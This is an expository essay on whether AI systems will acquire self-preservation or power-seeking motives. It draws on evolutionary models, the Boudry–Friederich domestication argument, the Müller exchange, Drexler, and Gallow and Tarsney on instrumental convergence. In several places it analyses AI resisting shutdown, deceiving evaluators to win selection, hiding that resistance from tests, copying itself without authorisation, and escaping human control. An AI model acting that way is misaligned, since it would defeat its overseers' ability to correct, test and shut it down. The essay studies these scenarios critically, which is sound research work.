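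The first program had about 375 copies when the memory filled up. Parasites usually appeared soon afterwards. In one case, an error in instruction 42 caused a program to measure its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lacked the copying code. They couldn't reproduce on their own, but they could run the copying code of a complete program nearby.

Some programs of 79 instructions then turned out to be resistant to parasites. When Ray placed one of the short parasites between two of them, it reproduced a little and soon disappeared, whereas parasites of the same type could live alongside the original program indefinitely. Later, a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that could get around the resistance. Other programs exploited the parasites. When a parasite called their copying code, they took over its processor and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites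 to extinction.

The surviving programs were now closely related, and a cooperative type spread among them. The cooperative programs had only 61 instructions each and could reproduce only beside similar neighbours, because each relied on the next to pass control back to it. Eventually cheats of 27 instructions appeared between the neighbours and took control as it passed. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

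Tierra supports step 6 of the argument, that agents protect their lineage against rivals. Resistance and counter-attack evolved in programs far too simple to want anything, and cooperation evolved among close relatives, as we would expect from Hamilton's theory. Tierra gives less support to step 3, that agents act to continue existing. The successful variants were better at getting their own code copied, but each program still became more likely to be deleted as it aged.

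Ray also built in the memory shortage that made Tierra's programs rivals, and nobody selected them for usefulness. Tierra is therefore better evidence about ecosystems than about AI products that customers can reject. Avida, a later system, is a little closer to breeding. According to The Brighter Side of News, its programs had protected memory and earned rewards for performing logical tasks. Even there, conflict between hosts and parasites caused more complex functions to evolve.

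### A model of AI that designs its successors

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people who warned of catastrophe from AI had no formal model of how it would happen. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) provides a model for the argument from selection. Unlike in Tierra, new programs in this model come from deliberate design instead of copying errors, and people decide how much each program reproduces.

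The model is a tree that starts from one program. Each program may design any of several successors, with a fixed probability for each, and these design successors of their own. No branch leads back to an earlier point. Harris uses a tree for two reasons. First, a mutation in DNA is usually small and roughly reversible, whereas an AI might design something with little resemblance to itself. Second, there are so many possible programs that arriving at the same one twice is practically impossible. The number that fit in one terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits.

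People can choose whether to run a program's successors, but not which successors it designs. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people give to its descendants. Suppose there are 10 units of a program with fitness 2, and it designs successor A with probability 0.7 and successor B with probability 0.3. The next generation then has 20 units, of which 14 are A and 6 are B.

A program's immediate fitness doesn't determine how its line will do in the long run. Suppose two lines each start with one unit. One has fitness 3 in its first generation and 1 in every later generation, while the other has fitness 2 in every generation.

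| Generations completed | Line with fitness 3, then 1 | Line with fitness 2 throughout | First line's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| 5 | 3 | 32 | 9% |
| 10 | 3 | 1,024 | 0.3% |

The first line leads after one generation and has almost vanished after ten. Harris measures long-run success with the "lineage exponent", which is the growth factor per generation that a line settles down to. If F₁, F₂ and so on are the average fitnesses of the line's programs in successive generations, the exponent is the value that

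(F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₛ)^(1/s)

approaches as the number of generations, s, increases. This is a geometric mean. For the first line it is 3^(1/s), which is 1.12 after ten generations and approaches 1. For the second line it is always 2. When the exponents settle down like this, the line with the higher one takes over.

An ordinary average could give the wrong answer. A line that alternates between fitness 4 and fitness 1/2 has an average fitness of 2.25, but it only doubles every two generations, so its exponent is about 1.41. After ten generations it has 32 units, against 1,024 for the steady line. A line ends if its average fitness is zero in any generation.

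Harris proves that a program's exponent is never higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's exponent reflects the best long-run growth that any of its branches can achieve. Most branches fall short of this. If every program has an exponent, those branches shrink to a negligible share of the population.

Selection in this model favours lineages over individuals. No program outlasts one generation, and an exact copy of a program counts as its descendant. Success depends on designing successors that will themselves have successful descendants, so the model doesn't support step 3. It doesn't support step 4 in general either, since a successor may have little in common with the program that designed it. A program whose descendants shared none of its goals could still have the highest exponent. Bostrom suggests telling software agents apart by their final goals, and by that criterion the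 same line would hardly have survived.

### When fitness rises

Harris shows that evolution need not make AI steadily fitter. In biology, average fitness can't fall from one generation to the next if there is no mutation, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. The increase equals the variance in fitness divided by the average. For example, if half a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1. The next generation is three-quarters the fitter type, so its average is 2.5, an increase of 1/2.

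When AI systems design their successors, the changes may be too large for this theorem to apply. In the simplest case, each program designs just one successor, which is less fit than the program itself, so fitness could fall from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on towards zero. Selection can't prevent this because there is no better line to select.

Harris finds a condition, "η-locking", that does make fitness rise. Every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest value that any line can reach, and almost all programs end up close to that value.

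Suppose η is 10 per cent and a program with fitness 2 designs all its successors, except its locked copies, to have fitness 1. One unit of the program produces 0.2 units of locked copies and 1.8 units of other successors. If these other successors and their descendants keep a fitness of 1, their total stays at 1.8 units while the locked copies double each generation. The locked copies outnumber the others by the fifth generation and make up 98 per cent of the population by the tenth.

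Under a weaker condition, where each program has a probability of at least η of designing a successor as fit as itself, Harris can guarantee only that the long-run growth factor is at least η times the highest reachable fitness. With η at 10 per cent and a highest fitness of 2, the guaranteed minimum is 0.2, so the population could still shrink. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking may leave a large share of unfit programs in the population.

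Under η-locking with limited fitness, the locked programs eventually take over. This resembles goal preservation, since they pass on everything about themselves unchanged. But Harris assumes programs can lock themselves and doesn't show that they would evolve this ability. He treats locking as something people might choose to build in if they can accurately measure how useful an AI is.

### Selection for deception

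People may not be able to measure a program's capability accurately. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate them. He assumes that programs pass on the two traits independently, so a program's deceptiveness doesn't affect how likely it is to design a capable successor. With η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts approach their highest reachable values.

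For example, if capability can add up to 5 to a program's fitness and deception up to 2, the population approaches a fitness of 7, which requires the maximum of both. Suppose two locked lines are equally capable and start at the same size, but one is honest with fitness 5 and the other is deceptive with fitness 7. After ten generations, the deceptive line is about 29 times as large as the honest one. The evaluators may have wanted only capability, but they gave computing power to whatever seemed capable.

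Harris suggests that people could avoid this by basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. Programs might still find ways to score well without doing what the designers wanted, but selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators. By the same mathematics, selection would favour honesty if evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough that deception lowered fitness on average.

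Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, reach a related conclusion with a different model. Each individual chooses one of two actions, and only the action that suits that generation's environment leaves any offspring. If the first action suits the environment in 70 per cent of generations, the fastest-growing lineage is one in which 70 per cent of individuals choose it. A lineage whose members all chose the first action would grow until the second was the one that succeeded, and would then die out. So here too selection favours a lineage in which many individuals leave no offspring in every generation.

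Lo and Zhao then let agents generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If the test is wrong, testing more variants only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Suppose the test rewards choosing the first action 90 per cent of the time when 70 per cent would be best. By their formula, a lineage with a perfect score typically grows about 14 per cent less each generation than it could. Natural selection acts on real results, so it can eventually correct the mistake, but this may take a long time.

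Harris calls his own model extremely simplified. The AI systems in it don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people do, and they can't combine parts of different programs. One line's fitness doesn't depend on what another does, so the lines compete only as Lewontin's two strains of bacteria do when they have plenty of broth. This makes the model a poor guide to whether lineages would attack their rivals. People also control fitness throughout the model, so it represents the breeder scenario and can't show how they might lose that control.

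### What selection implies about motives

Even if selection filled the world with AI systems that were hard to remove, we couldn't infer that they wanted to survive. Suppose two AI office assistants have lasted for years. One has survived because its customers built their payroll around it and replacing it would be a nuisance. The other has survived because it recognises threats to its existence and works against them. Selection has favoured both, and their records may look the same. But if someone offered the customers a free and easy way to switch, the first assistant would do nothing to stop them, while the second might try to sabotage the move.

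Harris thinks it is unhelpful to attribute intentions to the programs in the model. A program's designs follow predictably from its code and the computer it runs on, and the mathematics is the same whether or not the program has goals.

Hendrycks describes how selection might still produce a motive. If AI systems can edit their own values, some may come to value their own spread directly, and he expects these to outcompete systems that also value other things. Their advantage is reduced because spreading is useful for other goals too. An AI that wants to cure a disease may see that more copies of itself would help, and so may spread almost as energetically. But at some point it has to use resources on the cure. If this lowers the fitness of such systems from 2 to 1.98, and they start as half the population, their share falls to about 27 per cent after 100 generations. After 1,000 generations,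 the systems that care only about spreading outnumber them by more than 20,000 to one.

The thing that spreads may also be smaller than an agent. Developers can already merge models and move separately trained components from one model to another. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues compare this to bacteria borrowing genes for antibiotic resistance. A component that tended to be included in new models could become common even if it made each of those models easier to replace. Its lineage would then spread at the expense of the models' lineages, as the abnormal particles do inside Lewontin's mould.

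## The view that AI is bred by people and has no such drive

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that we should not expect machines to have a survival instinct, because animals have one as a result of natural selection and machines did not evolve. They wrote that AI can be intelligent without this instinct, and compared intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. In their view, people link intelligence with dominance because the two went together among our primate ancestors. Female Asian elephants are also very intelligent, but they live in close groups without clear hierarchies.

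Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, since his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from final goals. But his sand-counting machine has a reason to survive even without an instinct to, because it must survive to keep counting. So Zador and LeCun give a reason to doubt that AI will value survival for its own sake, but not to doubt that it will seek survival as a means to other goals. They also have no answer to Hendrycks if AI development is itself a form of natural selection.

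The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich published a stronger version of the view in 2025. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but argue that it still need not produce selfish AI, because people choose which systems to keep and copy, much as they choose which dogs to breed. They address only the argument from selection and leave the argument from usefulness outside the scope of their paper.

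### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. He places evolving populations in an abstract "Darwinian space" according to how closely they resemble a textbook case. In a textbook case, offspring resemble their parents closely but not perfectly, small changes in design usually make small differences to fitness, and individuals succeed because of their own traits rather than luck. Specialised cells, such as eggs and sperm, do the reproducing. Populations that lack some of these features are marginal cases. Empires, for example, grow at different rates but have no clear moments of reproduction, and most computer viruses copy themselves without varying.

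AI development differs from the textbook case in several ways, including the source of variation. Organisms get some of their variation from errors in copying DNA, and the cell's repairs miss at most about one error per ten billion letters in each generation. AI systems might also vary through copying errors, or designers could introduce the changes deliberately. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't make clear which he expects. Engineers can also make large changes at once or start from scratch, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps.

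AI systems also differ from most animals in how they inherit traits. Most animals get their genes only from their parents, but an AI developer can take an idea from a rival company's model, especially if the rival publishes its work. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection becomes less effective when lines of descent are tangled in this way. This is one of their weaker points because, as they acknowledge, bacteria also pass genes between lineages and have still evolved resistance to antibiotics. Tangled descent may be a stronger objection to step 4 of the argument, because it makes it hard to say which later systems are an AI's descendants.

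Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. People can use it to design new variants and to choose which ones to keep, and choosing has the larger effect. Even if variants arise at random, the result depends on who chooses among them.

Two populations can both meet Lewontin's conditions and still evolve in opposite directions. Suppose half the variants of an AI program resist shutdown and half accept it. If they spread without human control, each resister might leave three copies per generation and each accepter two, so resisters would make up 88 per cent of the population after five generations. If developers instead test every variant in each generation, discard 40 per cent of the resisters and make two copies of each variant they keep, resisters leave 1.2 copies on average and make up only 7 per cent after five generations.

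### Two meanings of "natural selection"

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of "natural selection". Hendrycks argues that AI will meet Lewontin's conditions, that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, and that AI will therefore tend to become selfish. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so they also cover breeding. But selection tends to produce selfishness only when it is blind, meaning that nobody with foresight chooses which variants reproduce.

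Hendrycks says in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree as far as Lewontin's conditions go, but they think the distinction is crucial for predicting which traits will evolve.

The main example for this view is dogs. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. This is selection by Lewontin's definition, because the dogs vary, they pass on their temperaments, and some leave more offspring than others. Yet it has produced roughly the opposite of selfishness. If AI companies, customers and regulators prefer obedient systems, the same process should make AI more obedient.

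Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, and they define it by who controls reproduction. It comes in degrees. Most house cats choose their own mates, so people have only partly domesticated them. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", because the definition does not require gentleness. Some breeders want fighting dogs, and the American Bully XL can be dangerous even to its owner. An army that bred AI for lethality would also be domesticating it.

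They also think that calling domesticated things selfish is misleading. People breed cocker spaniels with floppy ears because they like floppy ears. Saying that the dog's genes use the ears to manipulate people into breeding more spaniels explains nothing further. The same goes for an AI that spreads because customers find it useful.

The objection to Hendrycks works against the general inference from "AI will evolve" to "AI will be selfish". It is weaker against his example of an organisation that keeps one AI system because removing it would be too inconvenient. People do the selecting there, but nobody wants AI that is hard to remove. Darwin described a similar process, which he called "unconscious" selection and placed between deliberate breeding and natural selection. In it, people change a breed by favouring certain animals, without planning the result. People can therefore control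 reproduction and still not get the traits they would choose on reflection.

### Competition between companies

Hendrycks thinks companies will neglect safety to beat their competitors. Boudry and Friederich reply that other dangerous technologies became safer in competitive markets. Airlines compete partly on their safety records because passengers care about safety, and regulators and courts punish failures. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security lapses, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Safety standards in nuclear power also rose, although critics had predicted that competition would erode them.

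Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI could do harm in many unrelated ways. Engineers also understand the inner workings of reactors much better than those of AI. But for most of history breeders knew nothing about DNA, and they still chose what to breed. Sometimes the results surprised them, as when a new potato variety turned out to be poisonous. Boudry and Friederich think opaque AI could similarly surprise its makers without becoming selfish.

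The comparison works best for traits that people can observe. Passengers and regulators find out whether an airline's planes crash, and a breeder finds out whether a dog bites. It is much harder to observe whether an AI would resist shutdown given a good opportunity, particularly if the AI knows someone is watching.

### Could an AI pretend to be tame?

Boudry and Friederich consider the difficulty that an advanced AI might have "situational awareness", meaning it knows what it is, how people trained it and how its actions affect the world. It could work out that its developers discard selfish systems, and behave well until it was safe to stop.

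They agree that a selfish AI with this knowledge would try to undermine its own domestication. But they suspect the objection is circular, because it is meant to explain how AI could become selfish despite domestication, yet it starts with an AI already selfish enough to deceive its developers. They add that for natural selection to produce this selfishness, deceptive systems would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without the developers ever noticing and selecting effectively against them. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. They don't rule out a catastrophe caused by deceptive AI that arose in some other way.

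An AI with no built-in drive to survive can still have a reason to protect itself, because surviving helps it achieve its other goals. Boudry and Friederich count an AI as selfish if its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals. An AI that wanted only to cure a disease wouldn't be selfish in this sense, but it might still hide its intentions. Suppose it expects to contribute 100 units of progress if its developers keep it and none if they discard it. If answering honestly means a 40 per cent chance that they discard it, honesty reduces its expected contribution from 100 units to 60. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton says that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will adopt survival as one of them.

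So the AI doesn't have to be selfish to deceive in this way, but it must have a goal that it cares about beyond the test and expect its replacement to do less for that goal.

Once some systems have a motive to hide their resistance to shutdown, selection can preserve them. Imagine 1,000 variants, of which 500 accept shutdown, 490 resist it openly and 10 resist it but behave perfectly in tests. As before, the developers discard 40 per cent of the open resisters in each generation and copy all the remaining variants twice. After ten generations, for every 500 variants that accept shutdown there are about 3 open resisters but still 10 hidden ones, because the tests don't detect them.

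But the variants that hide their resistance to shutdown haven't spread at the expense of those that accept it, either. To replace those variants, they would need another advantage, such as the higher scores that Harris's deceptive programs get by fooling their evaluators. Boudry and Friederich can therefore draw only a narrower conclusion than they wanted, which is that domestication gives no advantage to AI that merely hides its resistance, though it may not remove that AI.

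Boudry has since given reasons for rejecting the argument from usefulness as well. In Quillette, he says it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation connect. In a longer version of that essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that people have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades. These programs now far outclass the best human players but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for self-preservation must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

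Chess computers are a poor test of Omohundro's argument, which applies to an agent that can recognize that being switched off would make it fail at its goal, and can act to prevent it. An ordinary chess program considers only positions on the board, and Boudry and Friederich themselves say that it has no conception of what it is or how it interacts with the world. Making it better at chess does not change that, so we would expect it to remain easy to switch off whether or not Omohundro is right.

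### The exchange of July 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who warned about evolvable AI in April 2026, think Boudry and Friederich are too reassuring. Boudry condensed *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* into a commentary for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and the three researchers' reply appeared on 2 July 2026. Both sides regard uncontrolled evolution of AI as a serious threat, but Boudry argued that the three had overstated how close it is.

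One disputed case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents that write code produce modified versions of themselves. Müller and colleagues described it as edging closer to an ecosystem, where nobody sets the standard of success. Boudry objects that people designed the coding tests that largely decide which agents have offspring. The two sides are looking at different parts of the process. *Real-World Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on robots that evolve as physical machines, classifies such systems by whether people assist with selection and whether they assist with reproduction. By this classification, the Darwin Gödel Machine has largely automated reproduction, while people still control selection. In Tierra, Ray's population of self-copying programs, people controlled neither. Boudry is right that the coding agents are still domesticated, but their domestication now depends on people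 keeping control of the tests.

Another disagreement is about how many people do the selecting. Once a company releases a model that anyone can download and modify, thousands of users may each keep whichever versions they prefer. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares it to how medieval farmers bred crops and dogs through countless separate decisions. He argues that breeders with different tastes make all AI less likely to turn out the same. He also argues that if criminals select AI for harmful purposes, the harm comes from their intentions, just as cigarettes are addictive because tobacco companies wanted to sell more of them.

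This explains where the harm comes from, but it doesn't show that the resulting AI would be easy to control. A criminal who wants software that evades security filters will keep the versions that evade them best. That is domestication by Boudry's definition, and it selects for some of the abilities an AI would need to escape its operators.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues also say that as AI grows more complex, people will have to judge it by its outward behaviour, and such tests can easily miss rare, catastrophic failures. They add that the conflict between making AI useful and keeping it controllable worsens this problem. For example, if a system fails badly once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the failure. If people then give the system ten million tasks a day, it will fail badly about ten times daily.

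In *What Does AI Want?*, his answer to the reply, Boudry accepts that developers will probably have to judge AI by its behaviour and that this is risky, but he says that dog breeders managed the same way for thousands of years. The comparison leaves out how widely AI is copied. A dog with a rare flaw can bite only the people it meets, whereas a model's flaw is present in every copy. The chance that testing will miss a rare flaw is a good reason to doubt that domesticated AI is safe. But the flaw could be of any kind, so this gives no particular reason to expect AI to protect itself.

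Müller and colleagues also worry about deception. They say that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI leverage over people, and that AI could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with inherited variation. Researchers have already demonstrated AI systems copying themselves, in some cases without authorisation. Müller and colleagues don't attribute this copying to evolution, but they think it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

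Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive. They learn from text written by people, so they produce deceptive text in situations where a person would deceive, just as they produce declarations of love when the story is a romance. He contrasts this with a moth whose markings mislead predators. The moth doesn't know what it is doing, but the genes for those markings become more common because the deception works. A model already in use, he says, gains no similar advantage from deceiving anyone. If developers notice the deception, they train the next version to avoid it.

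Boudry's test for real deception is thus whether some persisting thing has a stake in the outcome, meaning that the outcome affects how far that thing spreads. But an AI's successes can affect how far its design spreads, as they do for the deceptive programs in Harris's model. An agent can also have a stake without reproducing. If it wants to cure a disease and will succeed only if its developers believe a lie, it has a stake in whether they believe it.

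### Two senses of "goal"

Boudry's main point is that people use "goal" for two different things. The goals of evolved creatures are drives that persist across situations and come with a sense of self and a deep impulse to survive. Digital systems have goals only in the sense of narrow targets, which depend on the context and involve no self. A language model that nobody is using sits idle. Boudry thinks people who fear AI start with narrow goals and then reason as though those goals were drives.

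It's a useful warning, but Omohundro's chess robot doesn't fit either description. It has no sense of self or impulse to survive, but it has a goal that persists from one situation to the next, and this is enough to give it a reason to avoid shutdown. An AI agent in the middle of a long task doesn't simply wait for instructions either. If it keeps track of what it is trying to achieve and adjusts its plans around obstacles, it may treat shutdown as another obstacle, at least until the task is over. Boudry may be right that no present AI has the drives of an animal, but the argument from usefulness doesn't require them.

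The two sides also disagree about what to do while the question is open. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues want action based on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry answers that caution can also cause deaths. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine because of a risk of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more of them. But he accepts that a special rule for catastrophes may be reasonable, and he is open to regulating AI.

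### Drexler on what training selects

Boudry's claim that in AI no persisting thing has a stake draws on the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) argued that people expect AI to behave like a creature because every intelligence they have known was one. He revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*, after his proposal to think of AI as a pool of abilities that people can combine and direct.

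According to *The Resource Frame*, evolution selects whole organisms, and an organism that fails to stay alive can't pass anything on, so all of an animal's abilities developed to serve survival and reproduction. In machine learning, training selects a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by adjusting them to reduce its errors on a task. Researchers select the designs, training methods and data that make models perform better. No one ever scores a system on how long it lasts. Even a version that performs badly helps, because its errors show which way to adjust the parameters next.

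Drexler also doubts that there is always a single entity to preserve. An application may briefly use each of dozens of models. The copies of a model in a fleet of machines may all share what any of them learns, so the knowledge lasts although no individual copy does.

His sharpest point against the argument from usefulness is that rewards in training are signals for adjusting parameters, and training a system to win a game doesn't in itself train it to want to play often, or at all. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged because it wants there to be more good chess. A program might instead play superbly whenever someone starts a game and have no preference about whether anyone does. Both would win the same games, so we couldn't tell from their training results which one we had.

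Drexler accepts that instrumental convergence holds for systems that act on final goals, but he denies that intelligence alone makes a system act on such goals. He also expects exceptions. Models learn from the writing of people who want to live and gain power, and may imitate them when the context calls for it. Some designs and training methods could also produce more lasting goals. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that developers could make differently.

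Drexler's account of what selection acts on is incomplete. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares adjusting a model's parameters to the development of a single organism. On this view, selection acts on whole trained models and their lineages, which developers copy, modify, use to train successors, or abandon. Drexler's description of training can be correct even if selection also acts on finished models. But *Task Ecologies* equates a model's fitness with its performance on tests of many tasks, so this selection also favors usefulness, as Drexler says.

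Drexler thinks selection for usefulness has its own dangers. Social media companies selected algorithms that held people's attention, and those algorithms caused addiction and polarisation without pursuing goals of their own. AI that is very good at giving people what they seem to want could damage their judgement in a similar way.

He also says that his opponents have the harder case to prove, since they must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he need only show that some designs don't. That is a fair answer to the claim that any agent will protect itself, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen, because developers might not choose the safe designs.

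### If AI reproduced without human control

Boudry, Friederich and Drexler all describe AI whose reproduction people control. Boudry and Friederich say an AI "goes feral" if it starts copying itself without supervision, like a domestic animal that escapes and breeds in the wild. They agree with Hendrycks that if such systems varied and competed for computing power over many generations, selection could produce AI that sought dominance and aggressively resisted being switched off. Boudry supports the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating agents, and he thinks someone will probably release one eventually, by accident or on purpose.

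A ban requires some way to recognise the systems it covers. Rana and Singh, who want measurable thresholds, propose checking for five things:

- whether a system can create new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories or code carry over to them
- whether these can change
- whether something such as market success or evasion determines which versions last
- whether the system has access to outside resources such as browsers and cloud computers

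They would also require developers of high-impact systems to record each system's lineage, and would forbid those systems from acquiring cloud computing on their own.

An AI that escaped human control would not necessarily undergo blind selection. Boudry and Friederich point out that an intelligent AI might plan its own evolution, and they see no reason why its choices would be any blinder than a human breeder's. In that case, we couldn't predict selfishness from how wild animals evolved. But the AI would choose its successors according to the goals it already had, and people could no longer discard the results they disliked.

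Boudry doubts that even feral AI would end the world. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and after decades of competition between computer viruses and the people who fight them, neither side has won permanently. He acknowledges one exception, the several species of large animals that early humans drove to extinction. But he says those animals had nothing like human intelligence on their side, whereas people could use domesticated AI to hunt down feral AI.

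## The view that rational choice does not deliver the conclusion

Even if AI does have lasting goals, which Boudry doubts, the argument from usefulness may prove less than Omohundro and Bostrom thought. In stating instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers that many agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as survival, because these would help with a wide range of final goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. He says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals too, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail anyway.

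Some people answer that a superintelligent agent could get whatever it needed with only minor drawbacks. Gallow points out that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks minor is assuming something about the agent's desires. If any level of intelligence can go with any desires, as Bostrom thinks, we can't know in advance whether that assumption is true. For example, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse by stopping to collect resources, because the milk would arrive later.

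### Desires drawn at random

Gallow therefore treats the agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires. He gives each possible outcome a number for how well it satisfies the agent. The draw favours no outcome over another, high numbers are as likely as equally low ones, and each outcome's number is independent of the others. An outcome includes what the agent does along the way, so an agent that loves calculating pi may dislike interrupting its work to fight off its operators.

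Under these assumptions, an agent with only two options, such as blocking a shutdown or allowing it, is equally likely to prefer either if it has no further choices to make afterwards.

With three or more options, the agent may be more likely to choose some than others. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the same paper, gives the example of a choice between a certain outcome, a coin toss between two outcomes and a lottery over four equally likely outcomes. If the values of outcomes follow a bell curve, the probabilities of choosing these options are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent respectively. A lottery's value is the average of its outcomes' values, and averages are seldom extreme, so the certain option is more often the best of the three and also more often the worst.

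A random agent therefore favours options that leave less to chance, but only slightly. Gallow proves that it chooses any given option with a probability of at least 25 per cent when there are three options, and at least 12.5 per cent when there are four. This bias may even make the agent less likely to preserve itself, because a powerful new AI could make the future less predictable by continuing to run.

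### When one choice leads to another

Agents usually have reason to survive because surviving lets them do more later, so a single choice is a poor test of whether they would try to survive. Gallow also considers a game in which an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes, the agent has ten possible plans, only one of which takes the first prize. If its preferences are random, it is equally likely to like any of the prizes best, so there is a 90 per cent chance that it waits on the first day. In general, agents with random preferences are more likely to choose options that leave them more choices later.

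Gallow shows that this does not always amount to a bias towards survival, although it sounds like one. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again, for up to five rounds. Five of its six plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent equally likely to choose any plan would have an 83 per cent chance of playing at least once. An agent that planned to play all five rounds would have a 60 per cent chance of dying.

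The example depends on a safe option that ends the agent's choices. Shutdown is different because it also ends the agent's operation. So in the case that worries people about AI, Gallow's bias favours staying on, unless staying on also leaves much more to chance.

A reader of Gallow's draft made a related objection. Suppose that allowing a shutdown is one plan and that blocking it makes nine others possible. Between allowing the shutdown and any one of the nine, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. But if all ten plans are equally likely to be best, there is a nine in ten chance that the best one begins with blocking the shutdown. The reader's own example was an agent that could improve its technology on its first move and so have larger effects on the world with every later move. Gallow answered that such plans are favored by being numerous but disfavored by being less predictable,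 and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

Gallow concludes that we shouldn't think an agent is more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival. Given the objection, this is best read as a warning that the odds depend on the situation. He has shown that in some decisions random agents don't favour survival, but not that this holds when the alternative is the end of all their choices.

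Gallow finds clearer support for goal preservation. Suppose an agent will later choose between outcomes A and B. If it keeps its present desires, it will choose whichever it now prefers. If it changes them, it will choose B. Even if the agent also cares about the change itself, it will change its desires only if it prefers "change and get B" to both "keep and get A" and "keep and get B". If the values of these three options are drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times in three. Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions.

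### A reply that needs no random draw

*The Veto Variable* answers Gallow with an argument that does not depend on the distribution of goals. If a goal requires an agent to keep running for some time, shutting the agent down sooner sets the goal back "by entailment". For example, if an agent needs 100 days to finish its work and its operators shut it down on day 40, its goal is set back, however rare that goal is.

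This is correct, but it leaves open how many agents have goals of this kind. The reply doesn't apply to desires that other agents could satisfy or that shutdown itself would satisfy, and Gallow's random draw includes both. It is therefore more useful for AI built for long tasks than for "any agent". Even then, a good enough replacement would remove the loss.

*The Veto Variable* also assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, treats its goal as settled and expects no useful correction from the people who can stop it. If the agent thinks these people might know better, being stopped could help it. Even when shutdown would be a loss, the argument doesn't establish how large the loss would be, so it doesn't show whether resisting would be worthwhile.

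### Power as a range of options

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the argument than Gallow does. He describes an agent's situation as a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. Each strategy gives each outcome some probability. Tarsney says an agent is in a more powerful position if it can bring about a wider range of these sets of probabilities.

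Tarsney's random agent has goals about which we know almost nothing. We have no reason to link a given value with one outcome more than another, and we can't rule out any goals, except that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. He calls a kind of position weakly convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to choose it.

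He gives four definitions of a "wider range" and proves a result for each.

| What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Everything the other offers, and more | More likely to choose it |
| Everything the other offers, with room to improve the odds in every direction | Practically certain to choose it |
| A wider range once some outcomes have traded places | At least as likely to choose it |
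| The same, with room to improve the odds in every direction | More likely to choose it |

An example of the first definition has one door that leads only to tea and another that leads to a choice of tea or coffee. Half of all random agents prefer coffee and take the second door. The rest prefer tea and can get it through either door. If they choose by tossing a coin, 75 per cent of all agents take the second door.

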